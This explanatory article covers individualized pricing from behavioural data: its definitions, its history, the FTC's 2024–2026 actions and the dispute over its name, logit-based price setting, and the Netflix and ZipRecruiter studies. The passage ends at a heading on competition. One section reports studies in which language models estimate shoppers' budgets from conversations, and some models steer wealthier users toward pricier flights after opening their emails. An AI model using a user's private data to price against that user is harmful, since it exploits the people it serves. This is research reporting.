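# Individualized pricing from behavioral data and what shoppers can consent to

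## What individualized pricing is

Individualized pricing is the practice of using data about a particular person, such as purchases, location or browsing, to set the price or discount that person is offered. Under uniform pricing, by contrast, a seller offers the same price to every buyer at the same place and time. Americans mostly expect uniform prices. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, wrote in its *Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (2026) that people in a store assume anyone else there would pay the price on the shelf, and people on a retailer's website assume the same about the price on the page.

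In one of the agency's hypothetical examples, a grocery chain breaks that expectation by charging a delivery customer more for milk because its data show several children in the household. The milk is the same and the delivery costs no more.

The grocer in this example is guessing at the customer's willingness to pay, the most that a given buyer would pay for a given thing at a given moment. *Personalised Pricing in the Digital Era* (Gonzaga, 2018), a background note for the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, defines the practice as charging prices that rise with the buyer's willingness to pay, though they need not reach it. Willingness to pay doesn't depend only on wealth. *Explaining Surveillance Pricing and Other Data-Driven Pricing Practices* (Geoghegan, McBrien and colleagues, 2026), a glossary from two American advocacy groups, points out that necessity and desperation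 raise it too. Another of the FTC's examples is a hotel that charges a guest more because its data suggest a trip to a funeral, which makes the guest less able to refuse the price but no richer.

### Five buyers and one price

Suppose five people want to download a film that costs the seller nothing to copy, and they value it at 10, 8, 6, 4 and 3. The seller has to pick one price for all of them. Consumer surplus is each buyer's willingness to pay minus the price paid, summed over all buyers.

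| Uniform price | People who buy | Seller's revenue | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| 8 | 2 | 16 | 2 |
| 6 | 3 | 18 | 6 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 12 |
| 3 | 5 | 15 | 16 |

The seller charges 6 and collects 18 from three buyers, the most any single price can bring in. A price between two valuations never does better. At 5, for example, the same three people buy, but each pays 1 less. The buyer who would have paid 10 gains 4, the one who would have paid 8 gains 2, and the one who values the film at exactly 6 gains nothing. The other two go without, although each would have paid something for a copy that costs nothing to supply. The five valuations add up to 31, of which the seller collects 18, the buyers keep 6, and the remaining 7 is lost because two people don't get the film.

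A seller who could tell these people apart would have a reason to look at both the extra 6 that buyers would have paid if they had to and the 7 in business lost by charging a single price. What happens to each amount depends on how finely the seller can divide the five people into groups.

Besides being able to tell buyers apart, the seller needs enough market power to charge more than the cost of one more unit, and resale has to be difficult. *Personalised Pricing* (Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) takes both conditions from standard economics. If the person who values the film at 3 could buy it cheaply and resell it to the person who values it at 10, the high price would not last. Plane tickets and hotel rooms easily meet the resale condition because travellers usually cannot transfer a booking.

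### Practices that resemble it

Dynamic pricing changes a price with supply, demand or time, in the same way for everyone. An airline raises its fares as the plane fills, but two people who ask for the same seat at the same moment see the same fare. Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius describe a traveller who returns to an airline's website and finds the ticket more expensive. The plane may have filled up, which is dynamic pricing, or the airline may have registered the earlier visit and concluded that the traveller is serious about buying, which is individualized pricing. The traveller can't tell which from the higher price alone. Legislators also confuse the terms. According to Geoghegan and colleagues, Maryland's 2026 ban on individualized prices calls the practice "dynamic pricing". A single fare can also be both dynamic and individualized, since a company may use demand and personal data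 in the same calculation.

A group discount, such as the student rate at a conference, is a lower price that the seller announces for everyone in a category. The seller uses a fact about the buyer and may check it, but the student knows the rule, claims the price, and pays what every other student pays. With an individualized price, the seller sorts buyers using records, and buyers may never learn which group they were put in. The distinction becomes less clear as the groups shrink. Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius imagine a seller who divides students further by neighbourhood and browsing device to charge the richer ones more. Carried far enough, this leaves one person in each group. Official definitions include both group and individual prices. The one Gonzaga starts from, written by Britain's former Office of Fair Trading in 2013, covers prices that differ "on an individual or group basis".

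Risk-based pricing is harder to separate, because it does set a price for one person from data about that person. The trade outlet Customer Experience Dive reported that car insurers have long adjusted their quotes for a driver's location, age and driving habits. The difference is whether the seller is estimating the cost of serving the customer or the customer's willingness to pay. Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius cite the economist George Stigler, who defined price discrimination as selling similar goods at prices that differ in relation to their marginal costs. Suppose two drivers have expected claims of 500 and 750 a year, and an insurer charges them 600 and 900. Each premium is 1.2 times the expected cost, so on Stigler's definition the insurer is not discriminating. It would be discriminating if it charged the safer driver 700 because that driver rarely compares quotes. The FTC draws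 the boundary differently, treating insurance and credit as markets where personalized pricing is a long-established norm and keeping its warnings for markets where buyers do not expect it.

Random price tests are the practice that shoppers can most easily mistake for individualized pricing. A seller randomly shows people different prices for the same product at the same time to learn how many will buy at each price. In 2000, an Amazon customer deleted his cookies, the small files that let a website recognize a returning visitor, and saw DVD prices fall. Customers, who could not see how the prices were set, concluded that Amazon was charging its regulars more. Amazon replied that it had been testing prices at random, without regard to who the customers were, and refunded those who had overpaid.

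### The forms a price difference takes

The simplest form of individualized pricing is showing different shoppers different list prices. Geoghegan and colleagues cite a television station's investigation in Minnesota, which found that products in the retailer Target's app jumped in price when a customer entered the store's premises. They write that Target had presumably inferred that someone already at the store was less likely to shop around.

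Sellers can also individualize prices through private coupons. A seller shows everyone the same price but emails each customer a different discount code, so an outsider who compares the public prices finds no differences. Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius give this as one reason why researchers had caught so few sellers individualizing prices. Loyalty schemes can also individualize prices. A *Washington Post* writer found that the more he bought at Starbucks, the fewer discounts he received.

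A seller can also charge shoppers different fees. After reporters and campaigners exposed price experiments on the grocery delivery service Instacart, the company ended them and denied that they had been surveillance pricing. Geoghegan and colleagues say that its checkout fees still vary by user and by order. This variation alone does not prove that the fees depend on personal data, since orders differ in other ways.

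The last form changes which products appear first but not their prices. The travel site Orbitz detected visitors who used Apple products and steered them toward more expensive hotels, so a visitor who booked from the top of the page paid more. Writers disagree about whether this counts as individualized pricing. Gonzaga calls it price steering and treats it as separate because it changes the offers a person sees. Geoghegan and colleagues include it because it also relies on an estimate of what the shopper is willing to pay.

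Sellers prefer to speak of discounts, but a discount for some customers is a surcharge for the others, measured against what the favoured customers pay. If a shop lists a jacket at 100 and sends one customer a coupon for 20, that customer pays 80 and the rest pay 100. Everyone pays the same amounts if the shop instead lists the jacket at 80 and adds 20 for everybody except that customer. Whether the others pay more than they would have under a uniform price depends on what that price would have been. If it would have been 100, the coupon harmed nobody, but if it would have been 85, the others each pay 15 more. Shoppers cannot see what the uniform price would have been, and a seller can raise the list price before handing out uneven discounts, a form of pricing that Geoghegan and colleagues list separately.

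Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius surveyed 1,233 Dutch adults in 2016, and more than 80 percent found individualized prices unacceptable to some degree. About 65 percent still objected when the question described a personal discount, and it made little difference whether the discount went to the respondent or to someone else.

### From haggling to the price tag, and back

Uniform prices are fairly recent. For most of history, sellers sized up each customer and bargained, a practice that FTC (2024) staff traced back to the markets of ancient Mesopotamia. Sellers who did fix their prices often began doing so out of religious conviction or to sell in volume. Akbari (2023), in *Innovation in Pricing Mechanisms*, traces fixed prices to the Japanese draper Mitsui Takatoshi in the 1670s or 1680s, and to the English Quakers, whose leader George Fox asked merchants in the 1650s to charge everyone the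 same. Some of the Quakers' early customers were furious at losing the right to haggle, and other Protestants objected that a single price favoured the rich, who ought to pay more, an argument now made for individualized prices.

Department stores made fixed prices the norm. Around 1870, paper price tags appeared at Macy's in New York and Wanamaker's in Philadelphia. One reason, according to a radio report carried by Public Radio East (2015), was that the stores were hiring large numbers of clerks and didn't have to train them to bargain if the goods had price tags.

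Software has removed that obstacle because it can treat each customer differently without a clerk. The FTC's *The Rise of Surveillance Pricing*, a staff paper from January 2025, attributes the change to the combination of detailed data on buyers, algorithms that predict behaviour from the data, and online shops that can show each visitor a different page. The paper adds that online shoppers, unlike people in the same aisle, do not necessarily know what others are offered. People who haggled at a market stall knew the price was open and could push back, whereas an individualized price usually looks fixed.

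### The dispute over the name

In July 2024 the FTC ordered eight companies to supply information for a study of what it called "surveillance pricing". Two commissioners supported the study but objected to that term in concurring statements. Ferguson (2024) called it "an unfortunate exercise in question begging" because it implied the wrongdoing that the study was supposed to look for, and Holyoak (2024) asked for neutral terms on similar grounds. Ferguson became chairman in January 2025. The agency's August 2026 proposal uses the term "personalized pricing", as does the inquiry into nine airlines, ride-sharing companies and food-delivery firms that it opened in October (FTC, 2026).

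Critics answer that the softer word hides what matters. In Senate testimony in August 2026, Lee Hepner argued that Americans built their markets on roughly equal prices for everyone, and that dossiers on every person break with that idea of fairness (Hepner, 2026). FTC staff had given a more technical defence of "surveillance pricing" in 2025, saying it is the broader term because it covers data collection and its effects on which products people see. Defenders of the practice reply that the label is selective. The Daily Economy's *'Surveillance Pricing' Is Just Pricing* argues that seniors and students have always paid less, though nobody calls that sinister.

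The term "surveillance pricing" does affect opinion. Lake Research Partners' *Key Findings from Focus Groups on Surveillance Pricing* (2026), a memo for a group that campaigns against the practice, reported that the term pushed people who had barely heard of it strongly toward negative opinions. But a basic explanation of the practice had the same effect, and the findings came from just three online groups. The Dutch survey also suggests that the name isn't the only reason people disapprove. Its designers kept even the economists' usual term, "price discrimination", out of the questions in case it biased the answers, and most respondents still disapproved.

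The choice of term also does not reliably reveal a position on the practice. Gizmodo's *Trump’s FTC Wants You to Call Surveillance Pricing ‘Personalized Pricing’* argued in August 2026 that the spread of the milder term, "personalized pricing," meant business interests were winning. But its own example was Consumer Reports, a consumer organization that had adopted the term in a statement asking lawmakers to prohibit the practice.

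## How a seller estimates what one person will pay

A seller cannot look up what a person is willing to pay, and asking is of little use because buyers have good reason to name a low figure. So the seller estimates it from the person's behavior. The seller collects data, links it to one person, varies prices to see how buyers respond, fits a model of demand, chooses a price, and offers it to that person. The seller then updates the model with the outcome and repeats the process.

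### Collecting data and tying it to one person

The data can be very detailed. In January 2025, FTC staff summarized documents from six of the eight companies the agency had questioned about pricing tools (FTC, 2025). Some of the tools record how far a shopper scrolls down a page, whether they highlight a product's name with the mouse, and how much of a video plays before they close it. The tools can also record the device, browser, language setting and IP address, which gives a rough location. Sellers add their own records, such as past purchases and birthdays, and can bring in more from loyalty schemes, booking systems, customer support platforms and data brokers.

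Much of this data is useful only because a seller can infer things from it that the shopper never disclosed. Someone who sorts products from lowest to highest price may be short of money. In one of the staff's hypothetical cases, a seller infers that a shopper who picks fast delivery for infant formula is a rushed parent who will care less about the price. The staff could not fully tell from the documents how the tools make some of these inferences.

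A seller learns little from a click unless it can connect it to the same person's other clicks. Some tools therefore merge records from different places into one profile and attach it to an identifier, such as a browser cookie or the email address a shopper types in at checkout. Several of the companies stressed that cookies can serve as the identifier when the seller has no email address or phone number. An email address can also link a shopper's activity in a store to their activity online. For example, a shop can collect addresses when people join its loyalty scheme at the till, then send them offers that work only on its website, and from then on it can recognize the same customer in both places.

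### Learning how buyers respond to price

A profile describes a person but doesn't reveal what that person would do at a different price. For that, the seller needs a model of demand. A common one is the logit model, which gives the chance P that a person buys at price p:

P = 1/(1 + exp(−(a − b·p)))

Here exp means e (about 2.718) raised to a power, a measures how much the person wants the product apart from its price, and b measures how strongly a higher price puts the person off. At a price of a/b, the chance of buying is one half, so a/b is a central estimate of willingness to pay. With a = 2 and b = 0.1, that estimate is 20.

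Suppose a shop has always charged 20 and half its visitors buy. The values a = 2 and b = 0.1 fit that record, but so do a = 1 with b = 0.05, and a = 4 with b = 0.2. The most profitable price is 20 in the first case, about 31 in the second and about 16 in the third. The shop can't tell from its sales records which is right, because it has only ever tried one price. If it tries 25, then 38, 44 or 27 percent of visitors would buy under the three versions, and the shop can see which prediction comes true. Sellers run random price tests, including the one that got Amazon into trouble in 2000, to get this information.

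The economist Shiller (2016), in *Personalized Price Discrimination Using Big Data*, points out that a seller can't run these tests on one individual, except on someone shortsighted enough to treat each new price as a final offer. Anyone else who sees 25 today and 20 tomorrow will learn to wait. So the seller tests prices on many people and assumes that people with similar data respond similarly. In practice, a becomes the sum of a starting value shared by everyone and an adjustment up or down for each fact in the profile. The seller uses machine learning to estimate the adjustments. Dubé and Misra (2017), in *Scalable Price Targeting*, computed prices for a large digital firm from a database of customer features.

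### Choosing the price

Take a product that costs nothing to supply, like the film download. The seller earns p·P from each visitor on average. If it raises the price a little, it gains that little from everyone who still buys and loses the full price from everyone who drops out. On the logit curve, the share who drop out is b·P·(1 − P) for each unit of price. At the best price the gain equals the loss, so P = p·b·P·(1 − P), which simplifies to

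p = 1/(b(1 − P))

Because P itself depends on p, a computer finds the answer by trial. With b = 0.1 the results are as follows.

| a | Price at which half would buy | Best price | Chance of buying | Average revenue per visitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 15.67 | 36% | 5.67 |
| 2 | 20 | 20.00 | 50% | 10.00 |
| 3 | 30 | 25.57 | 61% | 15.57 |

The best prices are closer together than the estimates of willingness to pay, which run from 10 to 30, because the seller is unsure what each person will pay. Charging the keenest visitor 30 would lose the sale half the time and bring in 15 on average, less than the 15.57 the seller would get by charging 25.57. Charging the least keen visitor 10 would make a sale half the time and bring in only 5 on average, so the seller does better by charging more and selling less often.

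If the three types of visitor are equally common, the best single price is about 21.70 and brings in 10.06 per visitor. Charging each type its own price brings in 10.41, or 3.5 percent more.

A behavioral signal affects this calculation by changing a or b. Suppose that in past data, people who return to a product page within a day are more likely to buy at every price, equivalent to adding 0.2 to a. When a visitor with a = 2 returns within a day, the seller's best price for that visitor rises from 20 to about 21. Sorting by lowest price more likely indicates a higher b. If it raises b from 0.1 to 0.125, the best price falls from 20 to 16.

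Mistakes about a cost the seller fairly little. If a visitor's true a is 2 and the seller estimates 3, it charges 25.57 instead of 20, and its average revenue from that visitor drops from 10 to 9.31. The visitor either pays 5.57 more or goes without. Mistakes about b can cost the seller much more. If the true b is 0.1 and the seller estimates 0.05, it charges 40 and earns 4.77, less than half of what it could have earned. If it estimates 0.2, it charges 10 and earns 7.31. Overestimating how much buyers mind the price is therefore safer for a seller than underestimating it.

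### Delivering the price and updating the model

The seller then has to offer the price to one person without offering it to everyone else. Sellers can do this with coupons, fees and rankings, or by disguising an individualized price as an ordinary price change. *Discreet Personalized Pricing* (Shiller, 2022) describes a firm that sometimes sets its posted price to suit the customer who is just arriving, but changes the price rarely enough that the changes look like dynamic pricing. Shiller adds that pricing software could do this without anyone intending it.

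Afterwards the seller records whether the person bought and adjusts the profile. According to FTC staff, what someone does in an app or at a touchscreen in a shop can affect the promotions that person sees for days, weeks or months. Pricing tools can recalculate prices anywhere from once a month to every minute. But a seller that settles on one price for each type of customer again stops learning about b, so it has to keep varying its prices somewhat if it wants the model to stay accurate.

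Customers may also hold off buying if they understand that a shop charges people more after they have bought at a high price. Shiller cites theoretical work in which this behavior wipes out the seller's gain. He argues that data on unrelated behavior don't have this weakness. Few people would guess that visiting Wikipedia could raise the price of a DVD subscription, and even those who knew would be unlikely to change thousands of habits for one discount.

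### What browsing history added in the case of Netflix

Shiller got the Wikipedia example from his own estimates. His data covered 61,312 computer users and their visits to 4,788 websites in 2006, when Netflix rented out DVDs by post. For most users, the data did not directly record whether they subscribed, so he counted anyone who viewed more than two pages per visit to Netflix's site as a subscriber. By that measure, 15.75 percent of the sample subscribed, close to his estimate of 16.7 percent for all American households with internet access.

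He then trained a model to predict who subscribed. The sites that best predicted subscribing included the film sites IMDB and Rotten Tomatoes, the retailer Amazon, the price-comparison site BizRate and Wikipedia. With thousands of variables, some will correlate with subscribing by chance, so he left 5,000 people out of the fitting and used them to correct the model's overconfident predictions. Predicted interest differed about as much between two people in the same zip code as between two people in different ones, so the browsing data mostly held information that an address does not.

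Netflix's prices didn't vary, so Shiller faced the same difficulty as the shop that had always charged 20. He could estimate how likely each person was to subscribe at the existing prices but not how they would respond to other prices. He therefore assumed that Netflix had already chosen the most profitable prices it could while adding the same percentage to the cost of every plan, a rule that a former Netflix marketing executive had described to him. If that assumption is wrong, the estimates of price sensitivity are wrong too. He tested one such case, in which Netflix was charging half the ideal price in order to grow, and the percentage gain in profit hardly changed.

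Shiller (2020) found that individualizing prices based on browsing history would have raised Netflix's profit by 12.99 percent, compared with 0.25 percent using demographics alone. In the 2016 working paper, these figures were 14.55 and 0.30 percent. Under the individualized prices in that version, the median person would have paid about 4 percent less than the actual price, and the person with the lowest price nearly 10 percent less. One person in a hundred would have paid at least 17 percent more, and the person with the highest estimated willingness to pay would have paid 63 percent more.

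Shiller's estimated gain of 14.55 percent is a rise in total profit, after fixed costs. Netflix made only about 65 million dollars on revenue of 997 million that year, so the gain is about 9.5 million dollars, or just under 1 percent of revenue. The gain is also simulated, because Netflix never charged these prices, so the study can't show how many customers would have found out and left. The comparison between the two kinds of data is more reliable than the size of the gain, because both estimates rest on the same assumptions about Netflix. Demographics barely helped, since the model based on them alone never put anyone's chance of subscribing above one half.

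### What the FTC learned from the companies that sell pricing tools

Netflix would have had to build these tools itself, but sellers can now buy them from specialists. In 2024 the FTC began a study of that business. It ordered Mastercard, JPMorgan Chase, the consultancies Accenture and McKinsey, and the software firms Revionics, Bloomreach, PROS and Task Software to provide information. The agency chose them because they advertised such products. An official told reporters that none of them was accused of wrongdoing, according to AdExchanger's *The FTC Orders Companies To Disclose Info On “Surveillance Pricing”*.

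The companies had at least 250 clients between them, including grocery, clothing, health and beauty, hardware, convenience and department stores, as well as car rental companies, credit card issuers, online casinos and sports betting firms. FTC staff sorted the tools into three groups. Price targeting tools use data on buyers and markets to recommend a price. Segmentation tools put people into categories, such as likely first-time car buyers, so that a seller can aim promotions at them. Ranking tools determine which products a person sees first. A client can combine these tools, for example by using the categories to rank products.

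In one of the staff's illustrations, a pharmacy uses such a tool without changing its list price. It leaves regular customers out of a promotion because they will probably buy anyway, and sends discount codes to occasional customers who may stop shopping there. In the logit model, the regulars have a high value of a, so the pharmacy charges them the higher price.

Several of the companies told clients that their tools raise revenue by 2 to 5 percent, and several claimed that the tools increase margins by 1 to 4 percent. These are sales claims, and they include savings from automation as well as gains from higher prices.

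The findings don't include how many shoppers had paid an individualized price. The staff named no seller that had charged one, and their illustrations were hypothetical. The 250 clients include some that used the tools only to set prices for whole stores from combined sales data, and some that sell to other businesses. Some of the companies objected that their products were not designed to individualize prices. The staff had not yet measured any effect on what consumers pay.

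Ferguson (2025), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, made the same complaint more sharply, objecting to "hypothetical use cases rather than robust factual findings" and accusing the outgoing majority of rushing out a draft for political reasons. The objection is partly fair, because the summaries are good evidence of what the tools can do but weak evidence of how sellers use them. But the fuller report he asked for had not replaced the summaries by August 2026, when the FTC, which he then chaired, wrote that the extent of personalized pricing "is not well understood". That October, the FTC opened an inquiry to question companies that themselves set prices for consumers.

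### Reading a budget out of a conversation

The signals so far are records of behavior that the seller has to interpret. A conversation contains much more information. A shopper who types that their pushchair broke this morning and they fly on Friday has revealed a need and a deadline, and probably a high value of a. Before language models, a seller could use this information only if someone had created a variable for it. A language model can read the message and return an estimate directly.

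Alavi and Nozari (2026), in *When Agents Shop for You*, tested how well this works. They wrote six descriptions of people shopping for headphones, from a graduate student on a very tight budget to a serious audiophile, and privately assigned each a maximum price between 50 and 500 dollars. A language model played the shopper from the description, which contained no dollar figure, and talked to a second model playing the sales assistant. A third model then read the conversation and estimated the most the shopper would pay.

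Over 360 conversations, the model's estimate rose by about one dollar for each one-dollar increase in the shopper's assigned maximum. The average error was 48 dollars, and 58 percent of estimates were within a quarter of the assigned maximum. The model estimated 88 dollars for the student, whose assigned maximum was 50. Alavi and Nozari then removed everything that identified the shopper, such as jobs, hobbies and possessions, and the estimates barely changed. The model had been relying on how the shopper behaved, such as agonizing over a 40-dollar difference between two pairs or asking about technical specifications.

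Removing the dollar amounts and phrases about budgets made the estimates much worse. The model still put the six shoppers in the right order, but its average estimate for the audiophile jumped to 1,390 dollars, and only 2 percent of estimates were within a quarter of the right figure. Language models seem to guess high when they have no prices to go by. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (2026) contains a related result about models' own choices. Researchers had models vote on a tax tied to a local watershed and fitted a logit model to the votes. At a household income of 75,000 dollars, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 voted as if the household would pay 1,155 dollars a year, compared with 316 for people in a survey. The lack of prices is less of an obstacle for an actual seller, because its sales conversations are full of its own prices.

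A more serious doubt about the headphone experiment arises because one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, played the shopper, the assistant and the analyst. The results could partly reflect the model matching its own patterns for how an audiophile talks. The researchers also chose the maximum prices, and no real buyer confirmed them.

In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected complete ChatGPT histories from 1,057 users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. Of the Indian users, 212 also shared their Google and YouTube histories and reported their income. After a filter removed messages in which users openly stated traits such as age or religion, Meta's open model Llama 3.3 tried to infer each user's traits. Income was among the hardest to infer. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.56 for income from ChatGPT histories and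 0.62 from Google searches. It scored about 0.9 for gender from either source.

The model's mistakes also followed stereotypes. In the larger group, it took half of the women for men, often because they had asked technical questions, and it placed no user over 45 in the right age group. A seller relying on such inferences would more often set the wrong price for people who are unusual for their age or sex. Llama 3.3 was an older model by 2026, so newer ones may do better. But income is only a rough guide to what someone will pay for a particular thing.

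Models can infer a person's wealth from very little text when the signs are obvious. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) had 13 models recommend flights to invented users who made the same kind of request but had different emails in their inboxes. When a model could see only the subject lines, it recommended equally expensive flights to rich and poor users. Once it could open two emails, the price gap between the two groups was 248 dollars for Claude Opus 4.8 and 175 dollars for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini nearly always chose to open the two emails about money. However, the invented users were all clearly wealthy or clearly struggling, and most real inboxes would be harder to interpret.

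After estimating what someone will pay, a seller still has to set a price, and language models have done badly at this. In *PrefBench*, Lei (2026) had models sell packages of car options to simulated buyers over up to five rounds of offers. The models saw each buyer's age band, income band and responses to earlier offers, but not the buyer's willingness to pay. They closed more than 99 percent of the deals but made very little profit. The best model averaged 6,749 dollars, barely above the 6,572 that random prices earned and less than half of the 14,774 earned by a simple rule that made gradual concessions. The models had no training for the task, and a seller could avoid the weakness by having a language model read the conversation and a separate formula set the price. *FishBargain* (2025), a bargaining program for people selling on an online flea market, divides the work in a similar way.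 Because language models struggle with prices, one component only works out what the buyer is offering, including from remarks such as a request for 20 percent off, and another turns the chosen strategy and price into a reply.

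## Who gains and who loses

At a uniform price of 6, the seller earned 18 from the film, the five shoppers kept a surplus of 6, and the remaining 7 was lost. The table shows how these amounts change when the seller uses data to divide the same five shoppers into groups and charges each group the most profitable price.

| Groups the seller can tell apart | Prices | Seller's revenue | Consumer surplus | Value lost |
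|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 18 | 6 | 7 |
| {10, 8, 6} and {4, 3} | 6 and 3 | 24 | 7 | 0 |
| {10, 8} and {6, 4, 3} | 8 and 3 | 25 | 6 | 0 |
| {10, 4, 3} and {8, 6} | 10 and 6 | 22 | 2 | 7 |
| {10}, {8}, {6} and {4, 3} | 10, 8, 6 and 3 | 30 | 1 | 0 |
| Every buyer separately | 10, 8, 6, 4 and 3 | 31 | 0 | 0 |

If the seller can only tell the three keenest buyers from the other two, nobody is worse off. The keen buyers still pay 6, and the other two get the film for 3. Consumer surplus rises from 6 to 7, while the seller's revenue rises by 6. If the seller can also tell the keen buyers from one another, they lose their surplus. The only surplus left is 1, which goes to the person who values the film at 4 and pays 3 because the seller can't tell them from the person who values it at 3. With a separate price for each buyer, the seller takes that too.

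So fine data can eliminate buyers' surplus, while coarse data help buyers in some cases but not in others. Dividing the five into {10, 8} and {6, 4, 3} leaves buyers' total surplus at 6, but the two buyers willing to pay most each pay 2 more, and the next two gain 3 and 1. If the data instead group the buyer at 10 with those at 4 and 3, the seller charges that group 10 and loses the sales to the other two. Buyers' total surplus falls to 2, and the seller sells no more copies than before.

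The example assumes that there is only one seller, that the product costs nothing to copy, that the seller knows the valuations in each group perfectly, and that a unit of money is worth the same to every buyer. Each assumption affects who gains.

### The range of possible outcomes

*The Limits of Price Discrimination* (Bergemann, Brooks and Morris, 2015) considers every possible way for a single seller to group its buyers. Three limits apply to any grouping. Buyers can't lose from the trade, since nobody has to buy. The seller can't earn less than it would from the best uniform price, since it can ignore the data. The two sides together can't get more than the whole value of the trade. The paper proves that every outcome within those limits is possible under some grouping. For the film, the seller could earn anything from 18 to 31 and the buyers could keep anything from 0 to 13, as long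 as the total is no more than 31.

Five buyers can be grouped in only a limited number of ways, so reaching the extremes takes more buyers. Suppose there are thirty, six at each valuation. The best uniform price is still 6, which earns the seller 108 and leaves buyers a surplus of 36. In the 2013 working version of the paper, Bergemann and colleagues describe the grouping that is best for buyers. The first group contains everyone with the lowest valuation and just enough buyers with higher valuations that the seller earns as much from the group at the lowest price as at the old uniform price. The same step is then repeated with the remaining buyers.

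| Price for the group | Buyers at 3 | At 4 | At 6 | At 8 | At 10 | Revenue | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 54 | 48 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 36 | 24 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 18 | 6 |

In the lowest-priced group, the seller earns 54 by selling either eighteen copies at 3 or nine at 6. No other price earns more, so the seller has no reason not to charge 3. It still earns 108 across all three groups, while consumer surplus rises from 36 to 78. With enough buyers, a different grouping also leaves the seller's profit unchanged but gives buyers no surplus, because everyone who gets the film pays the most they are willing to pay and the rest go without.

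A seller choosing its own groups would have no interest in the grouping that is best for buyers. Bergemann and colleagues imagine an internet company that holds the data and releases them to sellers in whatever form most helps consumers. Even then, people who value the film equally would pay different prices. Of the six who value it at 10, three would pay 3, two would pay 4 and one would pay 6, so buyers would still have a reason to hide how much they want to see it.

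*A Note on 'The Limits of Price Discrimination'* (Kuwahara, 2026) gives counterexamples to a secondary claim in the 2015 paper, that any grouping with random prices has an equivalent with one fixed price per group. Changing the definition of a grouping repairs the claim.

Sales records can narrow the range of possible effects on consumers in a particular market. *Price Discrimination and Revealed Consumer Welfare* (2026) uses a seller's pricing choices to work out how much consumer surplus could have changed when the seller moved from one price to several. The seller would have charged the low-price group more if those buyers hardly cared about price, and would already have lowered its uniform price if they cared a great deal. Their actual sensitivity to price lies between these extremes, which gives a range for the change in consumer surplus. To get a single figure, researchers need an experiment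 that shows how buyers respond to many different prices.

### The ZipRecruiter experiments

Dubé and Misra (2022), in *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare*, ran a pricing experiment with ZipRecruiter, a website that matches employers with job seekers and charges only the employers. The customers were therefore businesses, typically with fewer than 50 employees and one to three jobs to fill. They paid 99 dollars a month.

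Over about a month in 2015, ZipRecruiter randomly quoted 7,867 prospective customers one of ten prices between 19 and 399 dollars. At 99 dollars, 24 percent subscribed, compared with 18 percent at 199 dollars and 11 percent at 399 dollars. Doubling the price from 99 dollars lost only about a quarter of the customers, and an extra customer cost almost nothing to serve, so ZipRecruiter had been charging far too little to maximize its profit.

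The researchers then fitted a logit model in which a (how much a customer wants the product) and b (how much a higher price puts them off) depended on what the customer had told ZipRecruiter before seeing a price. Customers had answered questions about things like their state, the kind of job and the benefits on offer. Twelve of these answers became 133 yes-or-no variables, each of which could shift both a and b. With 266 possible adjustments and fewer than 8,000 customers, the model could fit chance patterns, so Dubé and Misra used LASSO, which penalizes every adjustment and drops those that don't improve the fit enough to justify the penalty. They repeated the fitting 100 times with different random weights on the customers, and chose the prices that earned the most on average across the 100 versions.

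| Pricing | Monthly price in dollars | Share who subscribe | Revenue per prospective customer | Consumer surplus per prospective customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best uniform price | 327 | 12% | 39.01 | 95.22 |
| Individualized prices | 126 to 6,292 | 12% | 46.57 | 71.41 |
| Individualized prices with a cap | up to 499 | 13% | 42.21 | 93.28 |

Raising ZipRecruiter's uniform price from 99 to 327 dollars would increase revenue by 55 percent, and individualizing prices would add another 19 percent. Consumer surplus would fall by 25 percent. Per prospective customer, that is a loss of about 24 dollars, while ZipRecruiter would gain less than 8 dollars. Customers and the company together would therefore lose, and the share of customers who subscribed would hardly change.

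Even so, 63 percent of customers would face a price below 327 dollars, so many would gain a little while a minority would lose a lot. Small companies hiring part-time staff were the most likely to pay less, and companies offering full-time jobs with benefits the most likely to pay more. Dubé and Misra note that a regulator who cares about how evenly surplus is spread might approve. They used averages that give extra weight to customers with little surplus. Under individualized prices, the geometric mean rose by 1 percent, and the harmonic mean, which depends even more on the smallest values, rose by 39 percent.

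The 25 percent loss in consumer surplus is less certain than the gain in revenue. About a quarter of the individualized prices were above 399 dollars, the highest price anyone had been quoted, so the model extrapolated how those customers would respond. ZipRecruiter's managers said they were unlikely to charge more than 499 dollars. With prices capped at that level, consumer surplus falls by only 2 percent.

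The choice of comparison matters even more. The 63 percent who "pay less" do so relative to 327 dollars, a price ZipRecruiter didn't charge. After the experiment, it raised its price from 99 to 249 dollars for everyone. The median individualized price was 277 dollars, so most customers would have paid more than 249, and all would have paid more than the original 99. Dubé and Misra defend 327 dollars as the price a maturing company would eventually find, which is reasonable, but a customer in 2016 would have compared an individualized price with 249. Compared with that price, the capped individualized prices lower consumer surplus by 11 percent.

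In a test on new customers later in 2015, revenue per prospective customer was $22.57 at the old price, $37.79 at a uniform price of $249 and $41.59 with capped individualized prices. The model had predicted $25.50, $38.37 and $41.05. Revenue was 10 percent higher with individualized prices than with the uniform price, but the difference fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.069).

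Dubé and Misra also calculated what would happen if a law let ZipRecruiter use only some of its data. They sorted the variables into six sets and tried 62 combinations. Every combination left buyers with less total surplus than the uniform price of 327, between about 70 and 87 percent as much. But using less data did not always make the loss smaller. Customers would do worse if ZipRecruiter priced only on job benefits than if it also used the type of company and the number of openings. The five film buyers show how this can happen, since a coarse grouping can put a keen buyer with the wrong people. A law that bans particular variables could therefore leave buyers worse off.

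ZipRecruiter's managers expected no response from rivals, and the calculations leave competition out.

### When sellers compete

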